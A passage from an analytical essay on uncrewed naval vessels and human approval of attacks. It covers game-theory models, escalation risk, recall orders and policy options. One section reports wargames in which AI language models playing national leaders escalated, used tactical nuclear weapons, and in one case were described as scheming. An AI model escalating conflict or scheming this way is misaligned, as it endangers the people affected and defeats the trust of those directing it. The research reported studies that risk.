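Horowitz doubts that competition must lead to recklessness. Writing mainly about nuclear weapons, he argues that uncertainty about AI could make leaders more cautious. He also expects countries to take fewer risks with AI if they are confident they could retaliate after a nuclear attack. The naval equivalent would be a fleet that could survive the enemy's first attack. Like limited delegation, this would improve the outcome for a navy that kept human approval when its rival did not, and so reduce the pressure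 to copy.

But Horowitz also describes "hype periods", when people think a technology works better than it does. Suppose *c* is really 1.2 and *d* is zero, but both navies believe *c* is only 0.5. They think they are in a prisoner's dilemma, so both drop approval and score 0.8. If they had known the true value of *c*, they would have been in a stag hunt and could have kept approval for a score of 3. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that companies selling military AI may exaggerate the threat from rivals, which would encourage this kind of error.

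Fear of falling behind can also increase the actual value of *c*. Scharre expects militaries that think they are racing to cut back on testing. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect, which then caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. An untested targeting system would make more mistakes, so a government that rushes because it thinks *c* is small may increase it.

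Hegseth takes the opposite view. The national security site Lawfare quotes him as saying that military AI will be a race in which "speed wins", and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment" between people and AI. In terms of the game, he thinks a country loses more by lagging than by making mistakes. Sauer (2021) concludes in *Stepping back from the brink* that the strategic and ethical risks of autonomous weapons outweigh their military benefits. They disagree about *c* and *d*, and calling the competition a race doesn't settle who is right.

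### What the games leave out

People with different priorities shape a real government's decisions. An admiral may care most about losing ships, a foreign minister about neutral countries, and a manufacturer about the next contract. If the admiral decides, the navy may act as though *c* were small even when the country as a whole will suffer badly for the navy's mistakes.

A navy may also face more than one rival. Suppose *c* is 1.3 and *d* is zero, so that a navy will keep human approval only if it is at least 70% sure that its rival will keep it too. With one rival, being 90% sure is enough. But if the navy faces five rivals, is 90% sure of each, and must prepare for any one of them to drop approval, the chance that all five will keep it is only 59%, below the 70% it needs.

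Neither the stag hunt nor the prisoner's dilemma fits most conflicts between states well, according to *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, a political science article from 1983. It calls for better models of how states enforce agreements without a higher authority. That criticism applies to the model here, in which a state can punish its rival only by also ceasing to require human approval. A real government could also impose sanctions, arm the rival's enemies or close its ports to the rival's navy.

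The games also assume that a navy decides in advance whether to require human approval, but it could require approval in peacetime and carry software that lets its ships fire without it in a war. CNAS expects that in a large war between the United States and China, both sides would probably abandon any limits they had placed on themselves. A navy with the software ready can copy its rival within days, so it loses little by waiting unless the opening battle decides the war. That should reduce the pressure to drop approval first. But its rival will see that it could stop requiring approval at any moment, and may prepare its own vessels to do the same.

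## Would it make war more likely or harder to stop?

Dropping human approval would probably make a naval war harder to stop, because some vessels would be out of contact when the order to cease fire went out. Whether this would make war more likely is less clear. It adds several ways for a crisis to escalate, but governments have reacted more calmly to losing machines than to losing crews.

A conflict escalates when it becomes more intense or spreads. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, describe two ways this can happen without anyone intending it. In accidental escalation, a state does something it didn't intend to do, perhaps because a weapon malfunctions. In inadvertent escalation, a state acts deliberately but doesn't realise its rival will see this as crossing a line. Horowitz and his colleagues know of no war that began by accident, though accidents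 have often raised tensions.

### An accidental first shot

A vessel under unrestricted engagement could start a war without malfunctioning, because its orders would be to attack the first rival ship it met. A government that wanted to avoid a fight could not send such a vessel among foreign ships in peacetime. A more likely peacetime rule would let a vessel fire without human approval only when its software identified an attack on it. The danger under that rule is that the software could identify an attack when there was none.

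If 200 armed vessels followed this rule for 90 days and each met a rival ship once a day, there would be 18,000 encounters. If *p* is the chance that an encounter ends in a wrongful attack, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is 1 − (1 − *p*)^18,000.

| Encounters that end in a wrongful attack | Average number of wrongful attacks in 90 days | Chance of at least one |
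|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.8 | 83% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.18 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.018 | 2% |

To keep the chance down to 1%, the error rate would have to be about one in 1.8 million encounters. To be 95% confident of that rate, a navy would need to run roughly 5.4 million test encounters without an error. It could run that many only in simulation, which might not include the situation that would cause an error at sea.

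The errors would probably not be independent, because vessels with the same software share its faults. Suppose the average error rate is one in 10,000 but the mistakes come in groups of 18, perhaps because a new jamming signal causes every vessel in the area to make the same mistake. The average number of wrongful attacks is still 1.8, but the chance of at least one falls from 83% to about 10%. If it happens, 18 ships come under attack at about the same time. A government might believe that one attack was a malfunction, but it would be much harder to convince that 18 were.

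A crisis is also when a shared fault is most likely to appear. Ships on both sides start moving faster, turning off transponders and jamming each other, so every vessel meets unfamiliar behaviour in the same week. A clean record in peacetime would therefore be weak evidence of safety. Horowitz and colleagues similarly argue that leaders may come to trust nuclear warning systems too much because they have worked well in peacetime.

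An operator who must approve each attack can stop after the first mistake. In the worst case, an autonomous weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition, as Scharre points out in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016).

Some hostile behaviour at sea is also a message. CNAS notes that Soviet warships deliberately shouldered American ones in the 1980s, even though the two navies had agreed in 1972 to avoid dangerous manoeuvres. The American crews understood that the Soviets wanted them to leave and were not trying to sink them. Software might class a warship on a collision course as an attacker.

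Even a wrongful attack that kills people need not start a war. Iraq apologised for its deadly attack on the *Stark* in 1987, and the United States did not retaliate, but both governments wanted to stay on good terms. CNAS expects an incident between the United States and China to be more dangerous, because the two countries would probably disagree about whose waters it happened in and have made little use of direct links between their militaries.

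### Could two automated fleets start a "flash war"?

In May 2010, automated trading helped make American share prices plunge and then mostly recover within about half an hour. In an interview published by 80,000 Hours, Scharre asks whether automated weapons could cause a "flash war", in which the two sides' machines react to each other so quickly that people struggle to control the escalation.

Whether a single shot would spread like this depends on how many further attacks each attack provokes. If the average is one half, the exchange ends after two attacks on average. If each attack provokes two more, the number of new attacks doubles each round. A missile takes about 83 seconds to cover 25 kilometres, so if the next vessels fire as soon as each missile hits, there will be about 250 attacks within ten minutes, more than one for each of the 200 vessels in the example.

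The average should stay low if vessels are far apart or return fire only at whoever shot at them. It would be higher if each vessel treated an attack on any friendly ship as an attack on itself. Two fleets under unrestricted engagement would start fighting as soon as they came within range, even without provocation.

Ten minutes is still long compared with share trading, where computers act in milliseconds. The *Carney*'s crew made decisions about ballistic missiles in under 20 seconds, so a supervisor with a working radio link could probably stop such an exchange early. A president might not hear about it until it was over. At sea, a flash war therefore seems most likely among vessels that are close together and out of contact.

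After the 2010 crash, American stock markets introduced "circuit breakers" that briefly halt trading in a share when its price moves too sharply. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes something similar for military AI, with automatic limits on what a system may do once fighting passes a set intensity. But an exchange can halt trading for everyone, and nobody has that authority over two navies. Each navy could limit its own vessels, such as by making them stop firing after two shots until a person contacts them, but the enemy could then trigger the limit by attacking.

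The evidence for flash wars comes mostly from arguments and games. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) reports a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. RAND also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding rivals' signals, especially attempts to calm things down. But this was one exploratory game, so it shows that such escalation is plausible, but not how likely it is.

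### Pressure to strike first

Stability in a crisis depends on neither side gaining by striking first, which is difficult to achieve in missile warfare at sea. According to CNAS, the larger navy almost always wins, and a smaller navy might sink enough ships with a surprise salvo to become the larger one within minutes. In the earlier example of two ten-ship fleets, the fleet that fired second had already lost half its ships when it fired, and none of its missiles got through.

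Suppose a government rates the harm from a war at 60 if it strikes first and 100 if the enemy does. The expected harm from waiting is 100 multiplied by the chance that the enemy is about to attack, so striking first looks better once the government thinks that chance is above 60%. If a more effective first strike cut the harm to 30, the government would attack at any chance above 30%, and a false alarm could start a war much more easily.

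Dropping human approval could make a first strike less attractive. CNAS expects the United States and China both to focus on paralysing each other's command systems, and each has less reason to do so if the other's vessels can keep fighting after they lose contact. Delegating limited authority to fire would have much the same effect.

An uncrewed vessel also doesn't have to fire first to protect a crew. A captain who expects a missile has people aboard to think about, but a navy can order an empty boat to hold fire until something hits it. Losing a small boat such as a Corsair this way would be tolerable, though losing a large vessel full of missiles would be less so. The navy gets this benefit only if it orders its vessels to wait, and unrestricted engagement would instead let them fire first.

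But such vessels can also make a rival more nervous. Michael Klare, a professor of security studies, said in Responsible Statecraft's *Are killer robot boats coming to save us?* that Chinese officials would not know what an adversary's uncrewed vessels were doing, and might not know where they were, so they would have to assume the worst. Players in the RAND game changed the autonomy settings on their systems to show resolve. In a real crisis, the rival could not see the settings, so a government would have to announce them, and the rival might take the announcement as a final preparation for war.

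Horowitz and colleagues add that leaders who fear losing a very fast war may put their forces on higher alert or give field commanders more authority to fire. Automation can also give leaders more time. Software that interprets sensor data could reassure them that no surprise attack is under way, and automatic missile defences could let them wait before deciding how to respond. A navy can use both and still require human approval for attacks on ships.

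### Threats to nuclear-armed submarines

Several nuclear powers keep some of their missiles on submarines, which are very hard to find. A surprise attack would be unlikely to destroy all the submarines, so the attacker must expect retaliation. Klare worries that autonomous underwater vehicles could become able to track these submarines in real time. A country that thought it was about to lose its submarines might then use its nuclear weapons first.

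Horowitz and colleagues think this risk is probably overstated. An attacker has to detect a submarine, work out that it carries nuclear missiles, track it for hours or days, and bring a weapon within range. Cheap underwater vehicles have short-range sensors and limited power, and can send very little data through water. If each could hear a submarine from 10 kilometres away, covering a million square kilometres of ocean would take about 3,200 of them, without any spares.

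The attacker would also have to destroy all the submarines at almost the same time. If it had an 80% chance of destroying each one, it would destroy all of them only 41% of the time if there were four, and 11% of the time if there were ten. A single surviving submarine could still destroy several cities.

That analysis dates from 2019 and discusses small vehicles. China's new 40-metre vehicles have much longer ranges, which weakens the point about power, but seawater still limits what they can transmit. Watching narrow passages takes fewer vehicles. Chinese and British submarines must pass through some of these to reach their main targets, although China also has missiles on land that can reach the United States. Governments' beliefs could matter more than any of this, because a government that wrongly thinks its submarines are vulnerable might raise its nuclear alert level or let more people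 authorise a launch.

An underwater vehicle under unrestricted engagement could cause a nuclear crisis without tracking anything. It would fire at any submarine it did not recognise, which might be one carrying nuclear missiles. The victim's government would know only that one of its submarines had failed to report, and would have to guess whether somebody was hunting the rest. A vehicle that attacked only enemy submarines could make the same mistake unless it could tell which ones carried nuclear missiles.

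Horowitz and colleagues warn that if autonomous weapons gave one side a decisive advantage in conventional fighting, a nuclear-armed opponent might threaten to use its nuclear weapons to avoid defeat. They add that because much of the technology is commercial and fairly cheap, it could instead help weaker countries catch up, and those countries might then rely less on nuclear weapons.

### Wargames with AI players

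Some recent wargames use AI language models as players to test how a model might behave when advising or replacing a national leader. These models are very different from the software that aims a gun on a boat, but the wargames are still relevant because leaders in a fast-moving crisis may ask AI for advice.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which all five language models tested escalated to some extent, even when they had peaceful alternatives. In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), newer models played the leaders of fictional nuclear-armed states and used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the simulations. Payne compares Claude's handling of escalation to sophisticated human behaviour in a crisis, but describes GPT as over-optimistic and Gemini as scheming.

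League and Dawson (2026), of the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, got a different result in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* They put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. When the players set their own goals, they avoided war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the result was nuclear war.

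League and Dawson suspect that the goals a game sets may matter more than the model's character. They cannot be sure of the cause, because they ran each version only a few times and let players write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. They also found that models sometimes repeat real history. In their Napoleonic games, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever else had happened.

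If League and Dawson are right about goals, a vessel's orders could matter more than how capable its software is. Under orders for unrestricted engagement, a vessel has only one goal and cannot accept a lesser outcome.

### When the only loss is a machine

The best evidence that uncrewed weapons can calm a crisis comes from seven wargames that Lin-Greenberg ran with 28 players who had military experience (*Wargame of Drones*, 2022). In each game, a fictional country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft, and a team had 30 minutes to plan a response. The only difference was that four teams lost a drone and three lost a plane with four people aboard.

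None of the teams that lost a drone recommended a military strike, but all three that lost a crew did. "We are not going to war over a Predator [drone]," one team agreed. Seven games are a small sample, so Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers. They too preferred a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot was rescued.

Several real incidents fit this pattern:

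- In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet with a crew, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.
- On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone worth $130 million. The United States responded with a cyberattack instead of an air strike. President Trump said that it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been aboard.
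- On 14 March 2023 a Russian fighter hit an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea, and it crashed. The United States protested but did not retaliate with force.

The 2023 incident also suggests that countries take more risks with each other's drones. According to War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024), the Russian pilot dumped fuel and flew in front of the MQ-9, actions that would have broken a US-Russian agreement if the MQ-9 had carried a crew. In *The Remote Revolution* (2025), Lin-Greenberg argues that drones make clashes more frequent but less likely to escalate.

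The total risk of escalation depends on how many clashes occur and how likely each one is to escalate. If uncrewed vessels tripled the number of clashes but cut the chance of each one escalating by three quarters, the total risk would fall by a quarter. If they cut that chance by only half, the total risk would rise by half.

Cheap weapons may also tempt governments to start wars deliberately. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation, uses game theory to model two major powers in a confrontation over a third country. It finds that autonomous weapons may make war more likely by improving the chance of success, reducing the economic cost or increasing the political benefits of fighting, though none of these effects is certain. It also finds that robotic weapons made no significant difference to Russian public support for a military intervention.

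### When a machine sinks a crewed ship

In all these incidents, the target was a machine. If an uncrewed vessel sinks a frigate, the victims are people. The closest match in Lin-Greenberg's wargames is the three teams that lost a crew, all of which chose to strike back.

Nobody in those games had to respond to an attack that a machine had launched by itself. A government might be less angry if it believed that faulty software was to blame. The ship's owner could apologise and recall its other vessels, which would give both sides an excuse to stop. But the victim could not easily check the explanation, and might think that anyone who sends out such weapons is responsible for whatever they do.

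In the Atlantic Council's wargame about Taiwan, which came close to this situation, the team playing China escalated without waiting to find out what had sunk its frigate. This is only one game, but it suggests that uncrewed weapons lose most of their calming effect once they kill people.

### Would a recall order arrive?

On 4 May 1945 Admiral Dönitz ordered Germany's submarines to stop attacking. Three days later one of them, *U-2336*, sank two merchant ships off Scotland. Its captain later said he had not received the order.

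Uncrewed vessels would have the same problem. Suppose a navy has 200 underwater vehicles at sea, and each one surfaces once a day to check for orders. If jamming and bad weather leave each attempt with an 80% chance of success, about 40 vehicles will still be hunting one day after an order to stop, and about eight after two days. After four days there is still about a 27% chance that at least one has not received the order, and a vehicle with a broken receiver will never receive it.

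Horowitz and colleagues raise this problem in relation to Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-armed underwater vehicle. At its reported top speed, it would take about 41 hours to reach New York from the strait between Greenland and Iceland. If Russia could not call it back, the two governments might be negotiating an end to the war while a nuclear weapon was still on its way. Patrol vehicles carry much less destructive weapons but could stay out far longer. A vehicle with a range of 18,500 kilometres could travel at 10 kilometres an hour for about two and a half months.

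A recall order is easier to send than approval for an attack, because the vessel does not have to reply. Navies already send one-way messages to submerged submarines by very-low-frequency radio, which reaches a short distance below the surface. But the large transmitters on land are obvious targets in a war, and an enemy who learned to imitate the recall order could send the whole fleet home.

It would help if the navy set each vessel's weapons to shut down after, say, seven days without contact, much as the 1907 treaty required a floating mine to become harmless within an hour. A shorter limit reduces the risk that a vessel attacks after the war has ended, but makes it easier for the enemy to disarm the fleet by jamming its communications until the time runs out.

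### What would a ceasefire have to cover?

If some vessels might miss the ceasefire order, both governments would need to plan for attacks after the ceasefire begins. They could agree on a grace period in which a late attack would not count as a violation. A government could abuse the grace period by ordering one more attack and blaming a vessel that had lost contact. If each vessel had a seven-day timer, the grace period could at least have a clear end.

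Each side would also want to know roughly where the other's missing vessels were. A navy can hand over a map of its minefield, but if a vessel has been out of contact for a week, it can only give the area the vessel was meant to patrol. CNAS recommends that navies create a signal to show they have lost control of an uncrewed vessel. The owner could then ask its former enemy to sink it. This is much easier when nobody is aboard, because sinking a crewed submarine that had missed the order to stop fighting could restart the war.

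The rule for choosing targets also matters here. If the missing vessels attack only enemy warships, the other side can keep its warships in port until the grace period ends, and trade can resume. If they attack everything they don't recognise, merchant ships must wait too, as must any ship the owner sends to collect the vessels, unless they recognise it. Drifting mines went on sinking ships off China after Russia and Japan made peace in 1905, but uncrewed vessels would run out of fuel or ammunition, probably within a few months.

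Governments could also face less political pressure to stop. Scharre told Rodriguez that nobody has a good answer to how a war fought at superhuman speed would end. He expects that governments will not make peace just because their machines have lost, and that people will probably have to suffer and die first. If he is right, governments' restraint when they lose only machines could make a war less likely to spread but also make it last longer.

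## How can a navy that keeps human approval respond?

A navy that keeps human approval can respond in six main ways to a rival that drops it. It can drop approval too, let machines fire without approval only in defence, approve some attacks in advance, protect its communications, exploit the weaknesses of the rival's rule, or make the rival's choice politically damaging. It can combine most of these, and the best combination probably leaves a person deciding almost every attack on a ship.

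### Match the rival

A navy that keeps human approval can easily follow an opponent in dropping it, because this mostly means changing software and orders. Some senior American leaders have said that the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Bondar and Mande of CSIS recommend a milder course, in which operators gradually move from approving each attack ("in the loop") to supervising and intervening when needed ("on the loop"). They also want American exercises to start experimenting with autonomy now. They argue that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from each autonomous weapon it uses in Ukraine. That is a good reason to build and test such weapons. However, Bondar and Mande do not propose attacking ships that nobody has identified.

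A navy could also copy its rival only in part, by dropping human approval but still identifying its targets. Its vessels would then keep fighting when jammed, but it would lose its last check on faulty software. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that recognition software trained in one region can give confident wrong answers in another, with no sign to the operator that anything is wrong. A navy that copied its rival in a hurry might well be fighting in waters its software wasn't trained for.

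Matching the rival completely would also make the navy a danger to neutral ships, including the ones it may be trying to protect.

### Let machines fire only in defence

Under this option, machines may shoot down incoming missiles and drones by themselves, but a person must approve any attack on a ship with people aboard. This costs little, since most large warships already carry suitable guns and missiles. American policy makes defensive autonomy easier than other kinds, and Americans for Responsible Innovation exempts urgent defence from the limits it wants on autonomous attacks. The Pentagon is also trying to buy defensive weapons faster, and in November 2026 Hegseth reissued a memo meant to shorten the approval process for counter-drone weapons, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

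"Defence" is harder to define for an uncrewed vessel. The Pentagon's exemption from senior review has covered such vessels only since 2023, and the analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this change made armed robots easier to develop.

The Department of Defense limits the exemption for crewed ships to "local defense", but sets no such limit for uncrewed vessels. Uncrewed vessels may target only equipment, but that includes a frigate with perhaps 200 people aboard. If a navy sent an armed uncrewed vessel close to an enemy fleet and let it "defend" itself against anything that approached, the vessel would in effect be an offensive weapon. A navy that chooses this option therefore needs its own rule against automatic fire at crewed ships.

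An explosive drone boat can look much like a speedboat carrying a family, so a person should usually approve shots at small boats. If the ship detects the boat two kilometres away, that person will have a minute or more to decide.

A navy that only defends lets its rival choose when and where to attack. Each raid uses up the defender's ammunition, and the rival's vessels survive unless they come within range.

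### Approve attacks in advance

A navy can use a practical form of limited delegation, in which a commander makes the decision to attack before the vessel loses contact. For example, a commander who has checked that an area contains no neutral ships could authorise an uncrewed vessel to attack enemy missile boats there for the next two hours. After that, the vessel must stop attacking until somebody renews the permission.

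Work makes the fullest case for this, arguing that only a person may start a sequence of actions that could kill someone, but that the weapon may finish it alone within limits on place, time and target. Work's example is an American bomb that releases 40 small munitions, each of which finds its own armoured vehicle within seconds. Supervising them all would take 40 operators.

In the early 1980s the US Navy fielded a weapon of this kind, a version of the Tomahawk missile that flew towards an enemy ship's estimated position. If the ship had moved, the missile searched the area it could have reached. The Navy never used the missile in combat and has since retired it.

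The risk of attacking a neutral ship depends heavily on how long the permission lasts. Suppose 100 neutral ships a day pass through an area, and the vessel's software wrongly identifies 1% of them as enemies. A permission that lasts all day would lead to one wrongful attack on average. A two-hour permission would lead to about one for every 12 permissions granted. If only two neutral ships a day passed through, two-hour permissions would lead to about one wrongful attack for every 600 granted.

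A commander's permission still counts as human approval if the commander has picked out four particular frigates, but not if it covers "any missile boat in this area", because the vessel then selects the target. A government that used the broader kind of permission while promising human approval of every attack would be misleading people.

But it is also very different from unrestricted engagement, because the vessel must recognise its target as an enemy and the permission expires. Work considers that a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack satisfies the requirement for human judgment. Taken alone, that standard could allow a month-long permission covering a whole sea. But Work also requires the person to know enough about the surroundings, including whether civilians are present. This would rule out such a long permission, because nobody knows which ferries will be in a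 strait next month. A sensible limit is to let a permission last only while the information behind it remains accurate.

To stop commanders from gradually loosening these limits, a navy could require a new check of the traffic before each renewal, and it should never let a vessel renew its own permission.

### Make approval faster and harder to cut off

A navy can also keep approving each attack while shortening the delay and strengthening the radio link. Bryan Clark told the House Armed Services Committee in 2023 that the United States should look for an advantage in how it uses and commands its forces, not only in better weapons. China has built systems to jam important American networks, so the United States would be strengthening a link that China already plans to attack.

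A navy can keep the people who approve fire close to its uncrewed vessels. An officer on a ship 20 kilometres away can use a short-range radio link that is harder to jam than a satellite link to another continent. A navy can also use uncrewed vessels to find targets and crewed vessels to attack them. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment* reports that the US Navy once planned to use its larger uncrewed vessels this way, to find enemy ships and submarines. The uncrewed vessel then has to send only a position, and the people who fire are on the ship with the weapon.

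Both approaches put crews back within reach of the enemy, which uncrewed vessels are partly meant to avoid. They also require the navy to pay for relays, spare links and enough officers on duty to handle the busiest moments.

Human approval can also be too quick. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal attack, though commanders could waive this. Five seconds would stop a machine from firing before anyone could react, but it is too short to check a doubtful contact against other evidence. Attacks on ships usually allow minutes for a decision, so a navy could set a longer minimum for them.

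### Who commands the drones if their ship sinks?

The *Theodore Roosevelt* led the carrier group that took a US Navy drone boat on deployment in autumn 2026. The carrier had reached the Middle East by 23 November, as Ceder (2026) reports in *USS Theodore Roosevelt replaces USS George Washington in the Middle East*. The Navy has not named the drone boat or said what it carries, but its acting secretary, Hung Cao, invited listeners to "imagine having more guns out there", according to Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?*

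A navy that keeps human approval could have remote operators take over, but distance makes that harder. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the US Navy, has warned that what works in Ukraine would be difficult to repeat across 5,000 nautical miles of the Pacific.

The vessel is probably Seahawk, since its builder, Leidos, said in September that it was operating with the group. Seahawk can switch to another communications path if its main link fails, follow a route without GPS and steer around areas marked as off limits, according to Naval Today's *US Navy deploys USV with Carrier Strike Group for first time* (2026). A backup link doesn't help if the ship at the other end has sunk, so someone else must be ready to take over, with the authority to approve attacks and an up-to-date picture of the area.

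Before the fleet sails, a navy could decide which ships will take over the uncrewed vessels if their controlling ship is knocked out. Suppose each controlling ship has a 30% chance of being knocked out in a battle. If ten uncrewed vessels depend on one ship, there is a 30% chance that all ten lose their commander. If any of three ships can command them, and the losses of those ships are independent, the chance is 2.7%. Ships that sail together are often hit together, so the real improvement would be smaller. The surviving officers would also have more decisions to make while the battle was going badly.

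The vessels need orders for the time before anyone takes over. A navy could choose among these:

- Hold fire and leave for a set meeting point. This is the safest for everyone else, but the enemy can clear an area by jamming it.
- Hold fire and stay. The vessel's sensors remain in place, though the enemy may capture it.
- Finish an attack that a person has already approved, then hold fire.
- Carry on under a permission given in advance until it expires.

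Holding fire should be the default, with the last two as exceptions that a commander has to choose.

In 2012 the US Department of Defense barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from choosing their own targets if they lost contact. The 2023 directive omits that rule. The change may be smaller than it looks, because under both versions a weapon that chose its own targets would count as autonomous and normally need senior approval. But the old rule gave engineers a clear instruction, and any navy could adopt it.

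### Exploit the rival's rule

A navy that keeps human approval can exploit the weaknesses of unrestricted engagement without changing its own rules. It can use decoys to waste the rival's ammunition, gather merchant ships into convoys, and move trade to other ports, pipelines or coastal routes that the rival's vessels cannot easily reach. Uncrewed vessels also need fuel, repairs, replacements and launch sites, so the navy can put pressure on the ports and support ships they depend on.

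Decoys are cheap but need careful placing, since one that draws attack boats towards a shipping lane could get neutral sailors killed. Convoys need escorts, and merchant ships lose time waiting to sail. Rerouting ships costs more per tonne of cargo and works only where geography allows another route. Attacking a port on the rival's own coast could widen the war dangerously, especially if the rival has nuclear weapons. Stopping support ships at sea, or persuading other countries not to sell parts, carries less risk but takes longer.

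The rival will adapt, most obviously by having its vessels check what they are attacking. That would make the decoys less useful, but the rival would also have started to give up unrestricted engagement, a considerable success for the restrained side.

### Hold the owner responsible

A government could declare before any war that it will treat every attack by an uncrewed vessel as an act of the state that sent it. That state could not then escape blame by saying that the software had malfunctioned. This policy follows Work's principle that people cannot transfer responsibility for using force to a machine.

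The declaration takes almost no resources, but a promise to retaliate for every mistake would rule out accepting an apology that might end a crisis. It would be wiser to promise to hold the owner responsible for each attack, without specifying whether that means compensation, a recall of the vessels, sanctions or force.

The navy that keeps human approval would have to accept the same standard for its own mistakes. It would also need proof of which side was responsible for an incident. Neutral governments in 1905 could not tell whose mines had sunk their ships, so a navy should collect wreckage and tracking data and share them quickly.

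Proof would help it build a coalition with the countries whose ships the rival has hit. They could provide escorts, insurance and alternative ports, or close their own ports to the rival. Building a coalition can be slow and may fail. In March 2026, China and NATO both declined to help the United States, which had begun the war alongside Israel, reopen Hormuz. A navy that had not started the fighting, and had been careful with neutral ships, would have a better chance of getting help.

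### Reopening a strait

To compare the options, suppose an unrestricted fleet has closed a strait to an ally's trade. It keeps 50 single-use explosive boats there. Existing patrols destroy 10% of the boats each day, and the owner replaces them with five new ones. The ally needs at least 20 merchant ships a day and has enough stocks for 30 days.

After a while the number of boats settles at a level that depends on two things:

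**boats at sea = new boats per day ÷ share removed per day**

Suppose also that each boat at sea adds 0.2 percentage points to a merchant ship's chance of being hit on a crossing. With 50 boats, the chance is 10%. The table shows what would happen over 30 days with 20 crossings a day, once the number of boats is steady. All the inputs are invented.

| Response | Share removed each day | New boats each day | Boats at sea | Merchant ships hit |
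|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing patrols only | 10% | 5 | 50 | 60 |
| Add escorts that stop half of the attacks | 10% | 5 | 50 | 30 |
| Hunt the boats, but jamming blocks half of the approvals | 15% | 5 | 33 | 40 |
| Hunt the boats with reliable approval | 30% | 5 | 17 | 20 |
| Hunt the boats without approval, but identify them | 33% | 5 | 15 | 18 |
| Reliable approval and decoys | 50% | 5 | 10 | 12 |
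| Reliable approval, with half the supply of boats cut off | 30% | 2.5 | 8 | 10 |
| Reliable approval, decoys and half the supply cut off | 50% | 2.5 | 5 | 6 |
| All of these, plus the escorts | 50% | 2.5 | 5 | 3 |

If jamming blocks half of the approvals, dropping human approval saves 22 ships, but reliable links save 20 of those. Advance approval could also save many of them if the navy limited it to attack boats in waters that merchant ships had been told to avoid. Once approval is reliable, dropping it saves only two more ships, while cutting off half the supply of boats saves ten.

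Matching the rival completely does much worse. Suppose the navy sends 20 unrestricted boats of its own, which raise the share of enemy boats removed each day to 50%. The enemy would then hit 12 merchant ships in the month. If the navy's boats were as dangerous to merchant ships as the enemy's, they would hit another 24. The total of 36 is nearly twice as many as under reliable human approval, and the navy would have hit most of them itself.

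If the navy took every measure except matching the other side by firing without human approval, the number of boats would fall from 50 to fewer than six within six days. The ally could live off its stocks in the meantime. Escorted convoys would lose about one ship a day if they sailed on the first day, but only about one every ten days if they waited a week.

A real campaign would take longer. The navy would need days or weeks to gather escorts, and the rival might have hundreds of spare boats in storage, in which case cutting off parts would have no immediate effect. Shipowners might refuse to send their ships after the first loss, however good the odds. Neutral states could provide more escorts or cut the rival's supply of boats, but probably not in the first week.

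Underwater vehicles would be much harder to clear. If the navy could find only 5% of them a day, one new vehicle a day would keep 20 in the strait. Floating decoys might not fool their sonar, and many vehicles could stay out for weeks without visiting a port. The ally would then depend more on escorts and other routes, and it might have to accept less trade for months.

### What could a navy prepare now?

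A navy can do much of this before a war. It can decide what its vessels do when they lose contact, practise handing control of them from one ship to another, store decoys, and plan convoys and insurance with its allies. Exercises should include cutting the communication links without warning, because crews otherwise learn only how the system behaves when the links work.

Advance approval needs the most preparation. Under the 2023 directive, a major change to an autonomous weapon's software, targets or surroundings can require a new senior review. A navy that waits until a war to develop this option will be tempted to ask for a waiver instead. Human Rights Watch wants the Pentagon to limit waivers and make its reviews transparent. The Pentagon could at least publish the number of weapons reviewed and waivers granted, though publishing everything would help an enemy.

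Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, separate three checks that people often call "review". Lawyers ask whether anyone could use the weapon lawfully, senior officials ask whether it meets the policy on autonomy, and testers find out what it can do. All three are harder to do for software that learns from data. Its makers may finish the next version before testers are done with the last one, and a small change in the training data can alter its behaviour.

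Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies to catch problems during development. The scheme would be voluntary, which makes it easier to accept, but the companies with the most to hide could decline. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a stricter rule that would require companies to document their training data and known failures before they could win a contract.

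Early testing can save a navy from a bad purchase. The US Marine Corps was developing an uncrewed boat that could launch small attack drones at ships. Testers reported an early assessment of it in May 2024, according to *Long Range Unmanned Surface Vessel (LRUSV)*, from the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E). The Marines then ended the fast-track programme and planned to move the boat to the ordinary buying process in the 2027 fiscal year. The test report is classified, so the reasons for the change are not public.

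Testers should spend as much effort on whether a vessel follows orders to stop as on how well its weapon aims. They can check in peacetime whether the vessel holds fire when its permission expires, whether it obeys a new commander, and whether it goes where it should when it gets no reply.

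## What does the law of war at sea forbid, and could states agree on more?

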